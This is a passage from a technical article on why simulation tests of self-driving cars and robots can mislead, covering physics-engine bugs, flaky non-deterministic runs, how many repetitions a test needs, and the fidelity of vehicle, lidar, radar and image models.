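Xiao and colleagues ran 10,000 inputs on each of eight combinations of engine and scene. Of these 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) triggered errors. They classed 341 of these errors as possible false positives because the results showed no clear pattern of error. Even a simple scene with balls bouncing between walls triggered more than 1,000 errors each in Brax and Taichi.

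Thousands of inputs can trigger the same bug, so there are far fewer separate bugs. By publication, the researchers had traced the errors to seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. The researchers describe one bug from each engine.

| Engine | Bug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble | The contact solver applied each impulse twice when several objects collided at once | Velocities changed by twice the correct amount |
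| Brax | The engine modelled contact only at the end of each time step | Contacts within a step came late or not at all |
| Taichi | The compiler mistranslated one instruction when generating gradient code | Correct motion but wrong gradients |
| Warp | The engine stored and reused graphics-processor programs incorrectly | Some gradients were zero |

The Nimble bug could matter for a legged robot that lands on several feet at once. If the engine applies twice the impulse needed to stop the robot, the robot rebounds at its landing speed. The Brax bug let the drone fly through a cable in the earlier example. The bugs in Taichi and Warp don't change the simulated motion, so they cannot directly make a system that crashes pass a test, but they can spoil a controller's training.

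PHYFU also triggered 23 crashes in Taichi and a repeated crash in Nimble that forced the researchers to use an older version. An engineer would notice those crashes, but in the 5,932 errors the engines returned wrong results without any sign of failure.

The researchers had to exclude friction, so the experiment did not test the forces that tyres, feet and grippers rely on. They also had to make sure their inputs were physically possible, because over 70% of the robot arm positions they generated from random joint angles were not. Brax simulated an arm with its palm below the ground without giving a warning. A program that generates thousands of test scenarios could also produce impossible ones, and their results would look like ordinary passes and failures.

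### Bugs in robots, games and modelling tools

*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects that use AI to control robots. In 40 cases, simulations contradicted physical reality, and in 20 the simulated surroundings were incomplete, for example because an object was missing. Another 42 caused conflicts or collisions, either in simulation or with real robots. Software crashes were much more common, at 170, but they are also much easier to report. The study included only bugs with visible symptoms that the researchers could reproduce or see in a recording, so it probably undercounts small errors in motion.

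*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assembled a collection of physics failures in video games from YouTube, Reddit and an existing dataset. Of the 500 faulty clips, 40% violated gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, and 28.2% violated Newton's laws. Collision detection failed in 13.2%. These shares reflect what players found worth filming, so subtle errors, such as a car stopping half a metre too early, are unlikely to appear in them.

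Li and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise the failures. They mixed the faulty clips with 500 normal ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best method, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, was right 69.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a video check can only find errors large enough to see.

Many control engineers use general modelling tools such as Simulink, which can simulate a controller and generate the code that runs in the vehicle. Xiao and colleagues point out that testers cannot use physical laws to check such a tool, because users can build models that do not follow them. Testers can instead compare models that should behave identically. SLEMI, a research tool for testing Simulink, changes parts of a model that should not affect its output for a given input, then checks whether the output stays the same. MathWorks confirmed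 that nine of the problems SLEMI found were bugs. If such a bug affects the simulation but not the generated code, the test examines behaviour that the vehicle does not have. If it affects both, the vehicle behaves as simulated, but that behaviour is wrong.

One bug in the driving simulator CARLA affected the test oracle. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a scenario ten times. The car drove through a street barrier every time, and its motion looked the same in each run, but the simulator reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. A test for collisions would pass if none were reported. The researchers suspect a known fault in the collision sensor, which could register several collisions in a single frame.

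### Why identical inputs give different results

The barrier scenario was also non-deterministic, because the same inputs gave different results. A test is flaky if its verdict changes between runs although nothing under test has changed. Several features of simulation software can make tests flaky.

**Frame rate.** Many games set the length of each physics step to the time the previous frame took to compute. A busy computer therefore uses longer steps than an idle one, which changes the discretization error. A fixed time step removes this source of non-determinism.

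**Message timing.** Driving software consists of modules that run at their own pace and exchange messages. The planning module, which chooses the car's path, uses the latest message from each of the others. If it starts a millisecond before an oncoming car's new position arrives, it plans with the old one.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, can give different results. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but the input varies from run to run. In one scenario, Apollo's car had to drive around a stationary vehicle while another car waited at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, Apollo's car stopped behind the waiting car. In the other four, it drew alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the waiting car. Among 6,158 generated scenarios, the researchers found 187 in which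 collisions appeared or disappeared when they repeated the test.

**Thread order.** A simulator divides its work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. The order in which they finish may vary, and that can change the result of a sum because of rounding:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* explains that rounding does not cause non-determinism by itself. The same program on the same hardware repeats its rounding errors exactly if it performs the operations in the same order. But once two runs differ, the difference can grow. If a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ m doubled every 0.2 s, it would reach 11 cm after 10 s.

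Simulators use random numbers for things such as weather, sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the sequence repeatable. The simulation may still vary between runs if several threads draw from one sequence, because the numbers each thread gets depend on the order in which the threads draw.

**Leftover state.** A simulator may not fully reset between tests. When Osikowicz and colleagues ran scenarios one after another in MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, it did not set up each new scenario properly. They fixed this by explicitly resetting the environment before every run.

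### Repeating a test a thousand times

The game-engine study measured how much repeated runs of the same test diverge in CARLA. The researchers set up six tests at a T-junction, with cars, pedestrians or both, and ran each 1,000 times. The cars followed fixed routes without any driving software, so the simulator and its controllers were the only source of variation. They used CARLA's synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 s, and ran other programs at the same time to load the computer by up to about 95%.

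To tell a collision from a near miss, the study accepted a standard deviation of up to 1 cm in each road user's position across repeated runs. The largest standard deviation for any road user stayed below a billionth of a millimetre in tests with only pedestrians, but reached 59 cm in tests with cars.

The cars' paths spread far beyond the limit after a collision. When load was above 75%, they exceeded it even in tests without a collision. With both conditions excluded, the largest standard deviation was 0.98 cm.

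A collision can also make the paths of uninvolved vehicles vary between runs. In one test, a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later the path of a second car began to vary too. The researchers therefore recommend ending a test at the first collision. A test that ends there can show whether the car crashed, but not what happens afterwards, such as whether it hits someone else.

The computer's load matters because developers often run many simulations on one machine to save time. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at high load but did not remove it. In earlier experiments by the same group, the game engine's settings for more deterministic behaviour did not help significantly.

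The 1 cm limit on the standard deviation also allows rare, large outliers. If 999 runs agreed exactly and one was 31 cm off, the standard deviation would be only 0.98 cm. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, while three deviated by about 10 cm or more. At that rate, an engineer who ran the test only 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no outlier.

### How often test results change

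A difference of a few centimetres matters only if it changes a test's result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving system, and 100 for a fifth that was slow to run. They ran every test ten times, fixing the random seeds where the simulator allowed it.

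In four of the combinations, the car had to stay in its lane, keep its distance from other vehicles and fixed objects, and reach its destination. The table gives the share of tests that passed at least once and failed at least once in ten runs. The ranges show how this share varied across the requirements.

| Simulator | Driving system | Tests with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 4–16% |
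| CARLA | Pylot, made of separate modules | 0–6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | 0–40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot | 22–74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, lane-keeping on an empty road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and autopilot, so the simpler task must explain the much lower rate on an empty road. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot was steadier than Transfuser because its conventional controller can smooth out small errors from its neural networks. They did not establish what causes the flakiness, but they suspect the timing of messages between simulator and driving system, noise that the simulators add to camera images, and the behaviour of other traffic. The neural networks on their own gave the same output each time for the same input.

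Two of the researchers watched recordings of 40 flaky tests in CARLA, with ten runs each, to see whether engineers could remove flaky results by discarding obviously broken runs. Only one test contained something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around. In the other 28, every run looked like normal driving, but the car might hit another vehicle in one run and miss it in the next.

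Repeated runs revealed dangers that single runs missed. With Pylot, the researchers ran 20 searches of 50 random tests each. When they ran each test once, 19 tests failed the requirement to keep a distance from other vehicles. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, 66 failed. Keeping the worst result helps find hazards but overstates how often they occur. A scenario that fails in 20% of single runs would be recorded as failing 89% of the time.

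Running every test ten times takes a lot of computing, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to use a test's settings and first result to predict whether it was unstable. A test counted as unstable if its results varied noticeably between runs, even if the verdict stayed the same. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unstable tests found, were 85%, 82% and 96% for three combinations of simulator and driving system.

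The highest score came from BeamNG, where more than two-thirds of the tests were unstable. A program that called every test unstable would have scored at least 80% there, so the result is less impressive than it looks. With Pylot, the classifier missed about a quarter of the unstable tests. Each classifier also needed training data from 1,000 tests, each run ten times, and may not work for another simulator or driving system. Such a classifier could help developers choose which tests to repeat, but it can't replace the repetitions in a safety case.

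Osikowicz and colleagues used established driving benchmarks instead of random tests. They cut 25 long CARLA routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each scenario ten times with TransFuser++, a newer version of Transfuser. In 40 scenarios, or 31.3%, the number of traffic violations changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the car drove through safely, got stuck facing another car, collided with it, or hit both that car and a motorcyclist, depending on the run. None of the 200 scenarios run in MetaDrive gave varying results.

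In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated their experiment with a newer version of CARLA and 220 short scenarios, each built around one dangerous event. They found that 96 of the scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 were. The CARLA scenarios differed from those in the earlier experiment, and more of them may have been close calls, so the higher rate does not show that the simulator got worse.

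Both experiments counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changed between runs. A car that hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second fails both times, so the share of scenarios whose verdict changes may be lower. Most kinds of violation hardly varied. The exceptions in the second experiment were driving too slowly and colliding with other vehicles. In the flaky scenarios, the number of vehicle collisions had an average standard deviation of 0.32. For comparison, a scenario with a single collision across ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.3.

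The researchers compared the sensor data and driving commands from two runs, step by step, to find where they first differed. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor data. The researchers conclude that the main cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. If so, better initialisation could remove much of the variation. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged.

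### How many runs are enough

Huai and colleagues' traffic-light scenario failed in 4 of 20 runs. If its true failure rate is 20% and the runs are independent, a developer who runs it five times has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of seeing no failures.

To see at least one failure with a probability of 95%, the developer needs enough runs to make the chance of passing them all no more than 5%:

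0.8ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.8) ≈ 13.4, or 14 runs.

Rarer failures need many more.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of passing 5 runs | Chance of passing 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a simulator has a problem, but ten runs of any single scenario would more often than not miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

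Software developers often deal with flaky tests by rerunning a failed test and accepting it if it passes. This is dangerous for a safety test. If a developer allows up to three attempts, a scenario that fails in 20% of runs passes with a probability of 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and one that fails in 80% of runs still passes about half the time.

Flakiness also makes it hard to compare two software releases. If both fail a scenario in 20% of runs and a developer runs each once, their results differ 32% of the time, although neither release is better. To reliably detect a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the developer would need about 200 runs of each.

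These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs on the same computer may not be. If a failure occurs only when the computer is busy, fourteen runs while it is idle could all pass.

### Intended and accidental variation

One response is to make simulators fully deterministic. Engineers could then reproduce every failure, find its cause and check that a fix works. An assessor could also repeat a test from a safety case and get the same result.

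DeFT can reproduce the decisions of one part of the driving software, the planner. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a normal simulation, works out which ones the planner used for each decision, and feeds those messages to the planner again. With it, Huai and colleagues could reproduce the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions every time. It also cut the time to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

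But a deterministic result can hide a danger. If a scenario fails in 20% of runs and a developer makes it repeatable by holding constant whatever varied, there is an 80% chance that the repeatable version passes. The test will then pass every time, even though grip, sensor noise and other people's behaviour always vary on real roads.

Accidental variation between simulation runs does not represent the variation in real driving conditions. The order in which threads finish on a server is unrelated to how grip varies on real roads, so a 20% failure rate caused by thread order is not an estimate of the failure rate in traffic. It is still a useful warning that a tiny disturbance can turn a pass into a crash.

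A better approach is to choose the variation deliberately and make each run repeatable. For example, the car that travels at 20 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and has 40 m to stop must decelerate at 6.67 m/s² or more. If road measurements show that its possible deceleration is equally likely to take any value between 6 and 9 m/s², it will fail to stop in time in about 22% of runs. Unlike the failures of a flaky test, these have a known cause, and an engineer can repeat any failed run from its seed. The 22% also estimates how often the car would fail in this situation on real roads, provided that the measurements represent the roads on which it will drive.

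Osikowicz and colleagues make the same distinction between intended and unintended non-determinism. They give the example of a simulated lidar that randomly drops weak reflections, as a real one might, and argue that a seed should control all such randomness.

Message timing varies in a real car as well as in simulation, because the car's modules also run at their own pace. A planner that sometimes uses an old position in simulation may therefore do so on the road. Removing this variation from every test would hide a real hazard, but the delays on a busy server may be quite different from those in the car. Developers can measure the delays on the car's own computer and reproduce them in the simulation with a fixed random seed.

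## Models of vehicles and sensors

A simulator can solve its equations accurately and repeat every test exactly, yet still misrepresent the car. Its equations contain assumptions about tyres, brakes and sensors, and a wrong assumption affects every run in the same way. Comparing the results with physical measurements can reveal the error, but repeating the test or shortening the time step will not.

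### From a point mass to four tyres

Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, in *CommonRoad*, a collection of test problems for motion-planning software, describe four vehicle models of increasing detail.

The simplest vehicle model treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit. The limit represents tyre grip, which braking and cornering share. If the limit is 8 m/s², a car cornering at 4.8 m/s² can still brake at 6.4 m/s², because √(4.8² + 6.4²) = 8. But a point has no minimum turning circle, so the model would allow a car to move sideways into a parking space.

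The kinematic bicycle model merges the two wheels on each axle into one and assumes that each merged wheel rolls exactly where it points. The heading then changes at (v / l) × tan δ, where v is the speed, l the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. With v = 20 m/s, l = 2.8 m and δ = 2°, the car turns about 14° per second. As *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) points out, the model contains neither mass nor moment of inertia, so an empty van and a full one follow the same path.

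The kinematic model leaves out the slight sideways slip of real tyres in a bend. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) cites earlier research in which the model's error became very large once the sideways acceleration exceeded half the friction limit. For a car with a limit of 8 m/s², half is 4 m/s², which the car reaches at 20 m/s in a bend with a radius of 100 m. The 2° turn above requires 5 m/s², so it is outside the model's reliable range.

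The dynamic bicycle model adds mass and tyre slip. The version that Althoff and colleagues use also includes the shift of weight between the axles when the car brakes or accelerates. Its sideways force grows in proportion to the slip, whereas the force from a real tyre levels off. Their multi-body model includes this levelling-off and tracks each wheel separately, as well as the suspension and the pitch and roll of the body. It uses 29 variables to describe the car's state.

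One simulation compared three models of a BMW 320i driving into a left-hand bend at 15 m/s for one second. The car took the tightest line in the kinematic model, a wider one in the dynamic bicycle model and the widest in the multi-body model. A swerve around an obstacle would therefore look easiest in the simplest model, which makes a false pass more likely than a false failure.

Detailed models are also harder to set up, and any of their estimated parameters can be wrong. According to *BayesRace* (2020), the kinematic model needs only two lengths, which an engineer can measure directly on the car, while a dynamic model takes several tests to identify its tyre, drivetrain and friction parameters.

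### One wrong parameter

The example car travels at 20 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², so it stops in 35 m. With an obstacle 36 m away, it passes the test with 1 m to spare.

Suppose the road allows a deceleration of only 7 m/s². The car still covers 10 m before braking begins, which leaves 26 m. Its speed at the obstacle is √(20² − 2 × 7 × 26) = √36 = 6 m/s. The car passes the simulated test but would hit the obstacle on this road, and the only error in the simulation is a deceleration that is 1 m/s² too high.

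To stop within 26 m, the car needs a deceleration of at least 20² / (2 × 26) ≈ 7.7 m/s². If grip is only 4% lower than the simulator assumes, a pass becomes a collision. Engineers rarely know grip that precisely. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* uses a detailed race car model built at the Technical University of Munich, and includes a variant with 10% less grip because grip is difficult to determine. In the braking example, the same uncertainty allows outcomes from a pass to a collision at 5 m/s.

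### Calibration and compensating errors

Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its output matches physical measurements. A good match doesn't prove that the parameters are right, because one error can cancel another.

Suppose the real car reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s². From 20 m/s on a test track, it stops in 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 m. An engineer who believes the deceleration is 8 m/s² can reproduce this distance in a model by setting the reaction time to 0.68 s, even though both parameters are wrong.

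| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.1 m | 13.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 38.6 m | 38.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 79.3 m | 76.6 m |

The errors do not cancel at other speeds, because the distance covered before braking grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s, with an obstacle 78 m away, the simulated car stops 1.4 m short of it and the real car hits it at about 4 m/s.

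Measuring the stopping distance at two speeds would have exposed the mistake, because two measurements are enough to determine two unknowns, but a multi-body model has many more. The Munich researchers did not have the tyre parameters or exact suspension geometry of their race car, so they started from a road tyre and adjusted it to fit data recorded in a 2023 race at Monza, where the car reached 267 km/h. They got the best match by running the complete loop of car and control software and fitting the result.

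In almost every turn, their model predicted how far the car would stray from its planned line better than an existing open-source model did. This strongly supports using the model with that car and controller on that track. It is weaker evidence that each tyre parameter is accurate, because a controller steers more when the car drifts wide, which can partly hide an error in the modelled grip that might show with a different controller.

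### Delays in sensors and actuators

A model can also get the forces right but their timing wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, lists latency among the effects that simulators often neglect, together with drift in motion sensors and GPS errors from reflected signals.

Suppose the example car has to move 1.8 m sideways within one second to avoid an obstacle. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it moves ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 m and clears the obstacle. If the steering takes 0.1 s to respond, only 0.9 s remain and the car moves 1.6 m, which is too little. A camera image that arrives 0.1 s late has the same effect.

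The Munich model represents the steering as a pure delay followed by a gradual response. One of its simplified variants removes all actuator delays, so the car carries out every command immediately and perfectly. Developers can measure these delays on a real car, but they have to measure the whole chain from sensor to wheels, because short delays in several components add up.

### Three levels of sensor simulation

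Developers can simulate what a car detects at three levels. At the first, the simulator gives the planning software an object list with the exact position, size and speed of every nearby road user. This bypasses the sensors and the perception software. It is suitable for testing whether the planning software brakes early enough for a pedestrian on the list.

At the second level, an error model alters the list by removing objects, shifting them or adding false ones. The developer has to specify how often errors occur and whether they tend to occur in succession. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the error model removes the pedestrian from each image independently, ten misses in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. But if the real misses occur because low sun blinds the camera for one second in every ten, a car moving at 20 m/s regularly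 travels 20 m without detecting the pedestrian, even though the error rate is the same.

At the third level, the simulator generates raw signals, such as camera images, lidar point clouds or radar echoes, and the real perception software processes them. This can reveal errors that nobody specified in advance, but only if the sensor model includes the physical effects that cause them.

| Failure | Exact object list | Object list with errors | Raw signals |
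|---|---|---|---|
| Planner brakes too late for a detected pedestrian | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Planner reacts badly when a detection flickers | Missed | Revealed if the error model includes flicker | Revealed if the signals cause flicker |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | Missed | Revealed if the error model includes long gaps | Revealed if the camera model includes glare |
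| Rain produces false lidar points | Missed | Revealed if the error model adds false objects | Revealed if the lidar model includes raindrops |
| A barrier produces a false radar object | Missed | Revealed if the error model adds it | Revealed if the radar model traces reflected paths |

A simulator may model only part of a phenomenon. For example, it could render falling rain but no drops on the camera lens, so simulated tests would not show whether a drop on the lens can hide a pedestrian.

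Radar is particularly hard to simulate because its signals bounce off metal and walls and can return by several paths, an effect called multipath. If a metal barrier runs parallel to the road, 3 m to the side of a car ahead, an echo that travels by way of the barrier makes a second car appear 6 m to the side of the real one. If the simulator follows only the direct path, the second car never appears, and the test cannot show whether the software would brake for it. Echoes from two paths can also cancel each other, so that a real car briefly disappears from the radar.

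Radar models leave out some echoes even in simple scenes. *RadarTwin* (2026) compares simulated and real radar recordings of household objects. The simulation put the objects at the right distance and correctly ranked materials by the strength of their echoes. But the real recordings contained denser clutter from unmodelled room fixtures, and the liquid in a filled bottle made its echo stronger than in the simulation.

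### Which lidar effects change the car's plan

A basic lidar simulator sends out rays and records where each one first hits a surface. But some real pulses return too weakly for the sensor to register, some pass through glass or bounce off several surfaces, and others reflect from fog or exhaust fumes. In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) measured how much these effects influence driving software.

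Researchers recorded twenty 20-second drives on a California highway with three lidars and rebuilt each drive in simulation, with every vehicle in the same place. They then ran the same driving software on the real and simulated lidar data and compared what it detected and where it planned to drive. To add an effect to the simulated data, they copied the relevant points from the real recording.

| Simulated lidar | Agreement of detections (1 = identical) | Distance between plans after 5 s |
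|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles held still during each scan | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Basic simulator, with vehicles moving during the scan | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Basic simulator plus multiple echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Basic simulator plus missing returns and corrected distances | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Motion during the scan matters because a spinning lidar takes about 0.1 s per turn. A car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time, so it appears stretched or compressed. Most lidar simulators used in self-driving research at the time did not model this effect. Multiple echoes made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them brought the plans half a metre closer together.

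Because the added points were real, these results show how much a perfect model of each effect could help, but not whether anyone can simulate the effects that well. The software's plans also did not affect the recorded drive, so the experiment does not show how a 3 m difference would develop in a closed loop.

The study also shows a weakness in the common practice of judging simulators by comparing a detector's overall accuracy on real and simulated data. One combination of added effects slightly widened the gap between the two accuracy scores, even though the individual detections agreed better. A detector can also score equally well on both sets of data while missing different cars in each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly warns that real and simulated tests may give close estimates of the failure rate even when they find very different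 failures.

### Realistic images are not always useful

People tend to judge a driving simulator by how real its images look. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) distinguish four ways to compare a synthetic image with a real one: by its pixels, by the features a neural network computes internally, by the network's output, and by the consequences for safety.

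A tiny change in an image can alter what a network detects, so similar pixels guarantee a similar output only if the difference between them is within a range where the network's output is known to be stable. Even when two images produce similar internal features, the network's later layers can turn the small difference between those features into a different detection.

Many measures of realism compare whole collections of images or lidar scans rather than individual ones. *DRUM* (2026), a study of simulated lidar, notes that its own scores do not measure the quality of each scan. Other measures check a single property. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) compares how many lidar points fall on an object at each distance. This is a quick way to find a badly configured sensor, but it is not meant to predict how the driving software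 will perform.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the realism and usefulness of several systems that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A lower value means the sets are more alike. To measure usefulness, they gave the reconstructed images to two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, and scored each from 0 to 1 on how accurately it detected objects. They also measured how far UniAD's planned path differed from the one it planned with real images.

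| Images | FID | UniAD detection | VAD detection | Difference in UniAD's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.380 | 0.202 | – |
| NeuroNCAP | 40.4 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.80 m |
| Street Gaussians | 42.2 | 0.253 | 0.107 | 0.46 m |
| OmniRe | 47.2 | 0.263 | 0.107 | 0.56 m |
| AETHER | 16.9 | 0.265 | 0.170 | 0.41 m |

NeuroNCAP's images were slightly more realistic than those of Street Gaussians as measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), but UniAD detected objects only half as accurately in them. AETHER had a far better FID than OmniRe. UniAD's detection accuracy was almost the same with both, but VAD's was more than 50% higher with AETHER, so a simulator that is good enough for one network may not be good enough for another.

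Images from a reconstructed street get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route. Li and colleagues therefore let the car move sideways only as far as each network keeps at least 90% of its detection accuracy on the route, which was 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD. This limit is a better basis for trust than the look of the images, but the 90% is relative to accuracy on AETHER's images of the route, where UniAD's accuracy was already 30% lower than with real images. UniAD's driving score also halved when the car started 3 m off the route, although its detection had hardly changed. Starting off the route may be harder, but other parts of UniAD's perception may also have got worse.

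For a safety test, the most relevant comparison is whether the network makes the same dangerous mistakes on synthetic images as on real ones. Cheng and colleagues made synthetic versions of 90 real street scenes and counted the nearby objects that a detector found in one version but not the other. An object that the detector misses in the real image but finds in the synthetic one could lead to a false pass.

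They then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images to reduce this count. For images in the style of the CARLA simulator, one detector did best with higher contrast and brightness, with 105 disagreements compared with 123 at its worst setting. Another did best with both turned down. The best setting for nearby objects was not always the best for all objects. The researchers chose and judged the settings on the same 90 images, so the improvement may not carry over to new scenes.

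### The same output for a different reason

A network's outputs for real and simulated images can agree by coincidence. A steering network could produce the same angle for a real road and its synthetic copy while relying on the lane markings in the real image and a rendering fault in the sky in the synthetic one. If the fault changes in the next scene, the agreement may disappear. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) presents a way to test for mechanism parity, which means that a network relies on the same evidence in both images.

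Their method has four steps.

1. They give a fixed network a real image and a synthetic image of the same scene.
2. For each image, they search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels change most are taken as the evidence behind the output.
3. They average each map of changes over a 16 × 16 grid and calculate the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps.
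4. They also average the changes by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to find out which ones gained or lost influence.

The researchers made 2,880 comparisons using 96 real images, ten image generators and three networks. One network predicted the steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and matching output but also ranked high for mismatch in evidence. The expected share would be 13.5% if the two rankings were unrelated, so a good match in appearance and output did not make a mismatch in evidence less likely.

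Output agreement correlated only weakly with evidence mismatch. The correlation was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines, and all three were close to zero on 60 pairs of images from two other scenes. It would have been strongly negative if matching outputs reliably meant matching evidence. Across the main set, poles, traffic lights, vegetation and terrain had less influence in the synthetic images than in the real ones.

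A weak correlation could also mean that the method measures nothing useful, so the researchers tested it on a case where they knew the answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. They then set the patch so that both copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original network's. The method still distinguished the two copies. The first copy's evidence was concentrated in the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, compared with 0.7 times for the second, and the first copy's mismatch with the original network was about twice as large. A similar test did not work for the other two networks.

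The researchers also tried to use the measure to train better image generators, but found no significant improvement. The group's earlier paper, *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), reported that such calibration helped in experiments on 2,126 pairs. The earlier study adjusted only a few parameters, while the new one retrained whole generators and used a stricter test, so it is unclear which change explains the different results.

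The 14.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often simulators mislead, because the ranking is relative and the generators were often poor. Three of the ten failed to reproduce the scenes properly, and the average output agreement for lane lines was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. When Safaei and colleagues located the evidence with a second method, its mismatch scores correlated well with the first method's for the drivable area (0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Matching outputs had little connection to matching evidence under either method, but the score for any single image depends heavily on the method. The experiment also used single camera images and involved no driving. The researchers recommend the measure for choosing which scenes to investigate further, and warn that a good score does not show that a system is safe.

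### Who decides which details matter

How much fidelity a model needs depends on the question the test is meant to answer, so developers need not perfect details that cannot affect the result. Althoff and colleagues note that for a parking manoeuvre, tyre slip is unimportant but the minimum turning circle is essential, so the kinematic model is adequate and the point mass is not. For an emergency swerve on a wet road, neither model is adequate.

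Someone must also decide which details matter in a model of a vehicle or sensor, often before anyone has seen the failure that the test is supposed to find. Cheng and colleagues treated small objects in an image as too distant to affect safety, and acknowledge that this is a crude substitute for a proper safety analysis. The assumption may work in a town, but on a motorway at 36 m/s, a car that reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 99 m to stop, so a motorcycle 100 m ahead matters even though it occupies only a few pixels.

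Under EU rules for driverless vehicles, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for safety and may choose its own metrics if it can justify them, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). The criteria and metrics influence which simulator errors look important. The approval authority can challenge these choices, but it has to notice what the manufacturer left out.

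Developers can test some of these decisions. The Munich researchers thought they could not predict which effects would matter once the controller was in the loop, so they modelled as many as they could and then removed them one at a time. If removing the delay in the tyres never changes a verdict, a model without it is enough for that set of tests. This method only works for effects that the detailed model contains, so it could not show that standing water is unimportant if no version of the model includes it.

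Manivasagam and colleagues' method does not have this limitation, because it compares the simulation with a real recording and can reveal a difference in the car's plan before anyone has identified the cause. But the recording has to contain the relevant conditions, and theirs came from a single Californian highway. Testing whether snow on the sensor matters would require a recording made in snow.

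## Simulated road users and AI-generated scenes

A simulated driving test also needs drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, whose behavior depends partly on what the tested car does. Developers replay the recorded movements of real road users, write rules for simulated ones, or train neural networks to imitate human behavior. In the newest simulators, a neural network generates the whole scene.

### Replaying recorded traffic

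In log replay, the simulator moves every other road user exactly as a real vehicle's sensors recorded it. The traffic is as realistic as possible while the tested car stays on the recording car's path. Once the tested car deviates, the other road users keep moving as if the recording car were still there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares this to stepping into a video replay.

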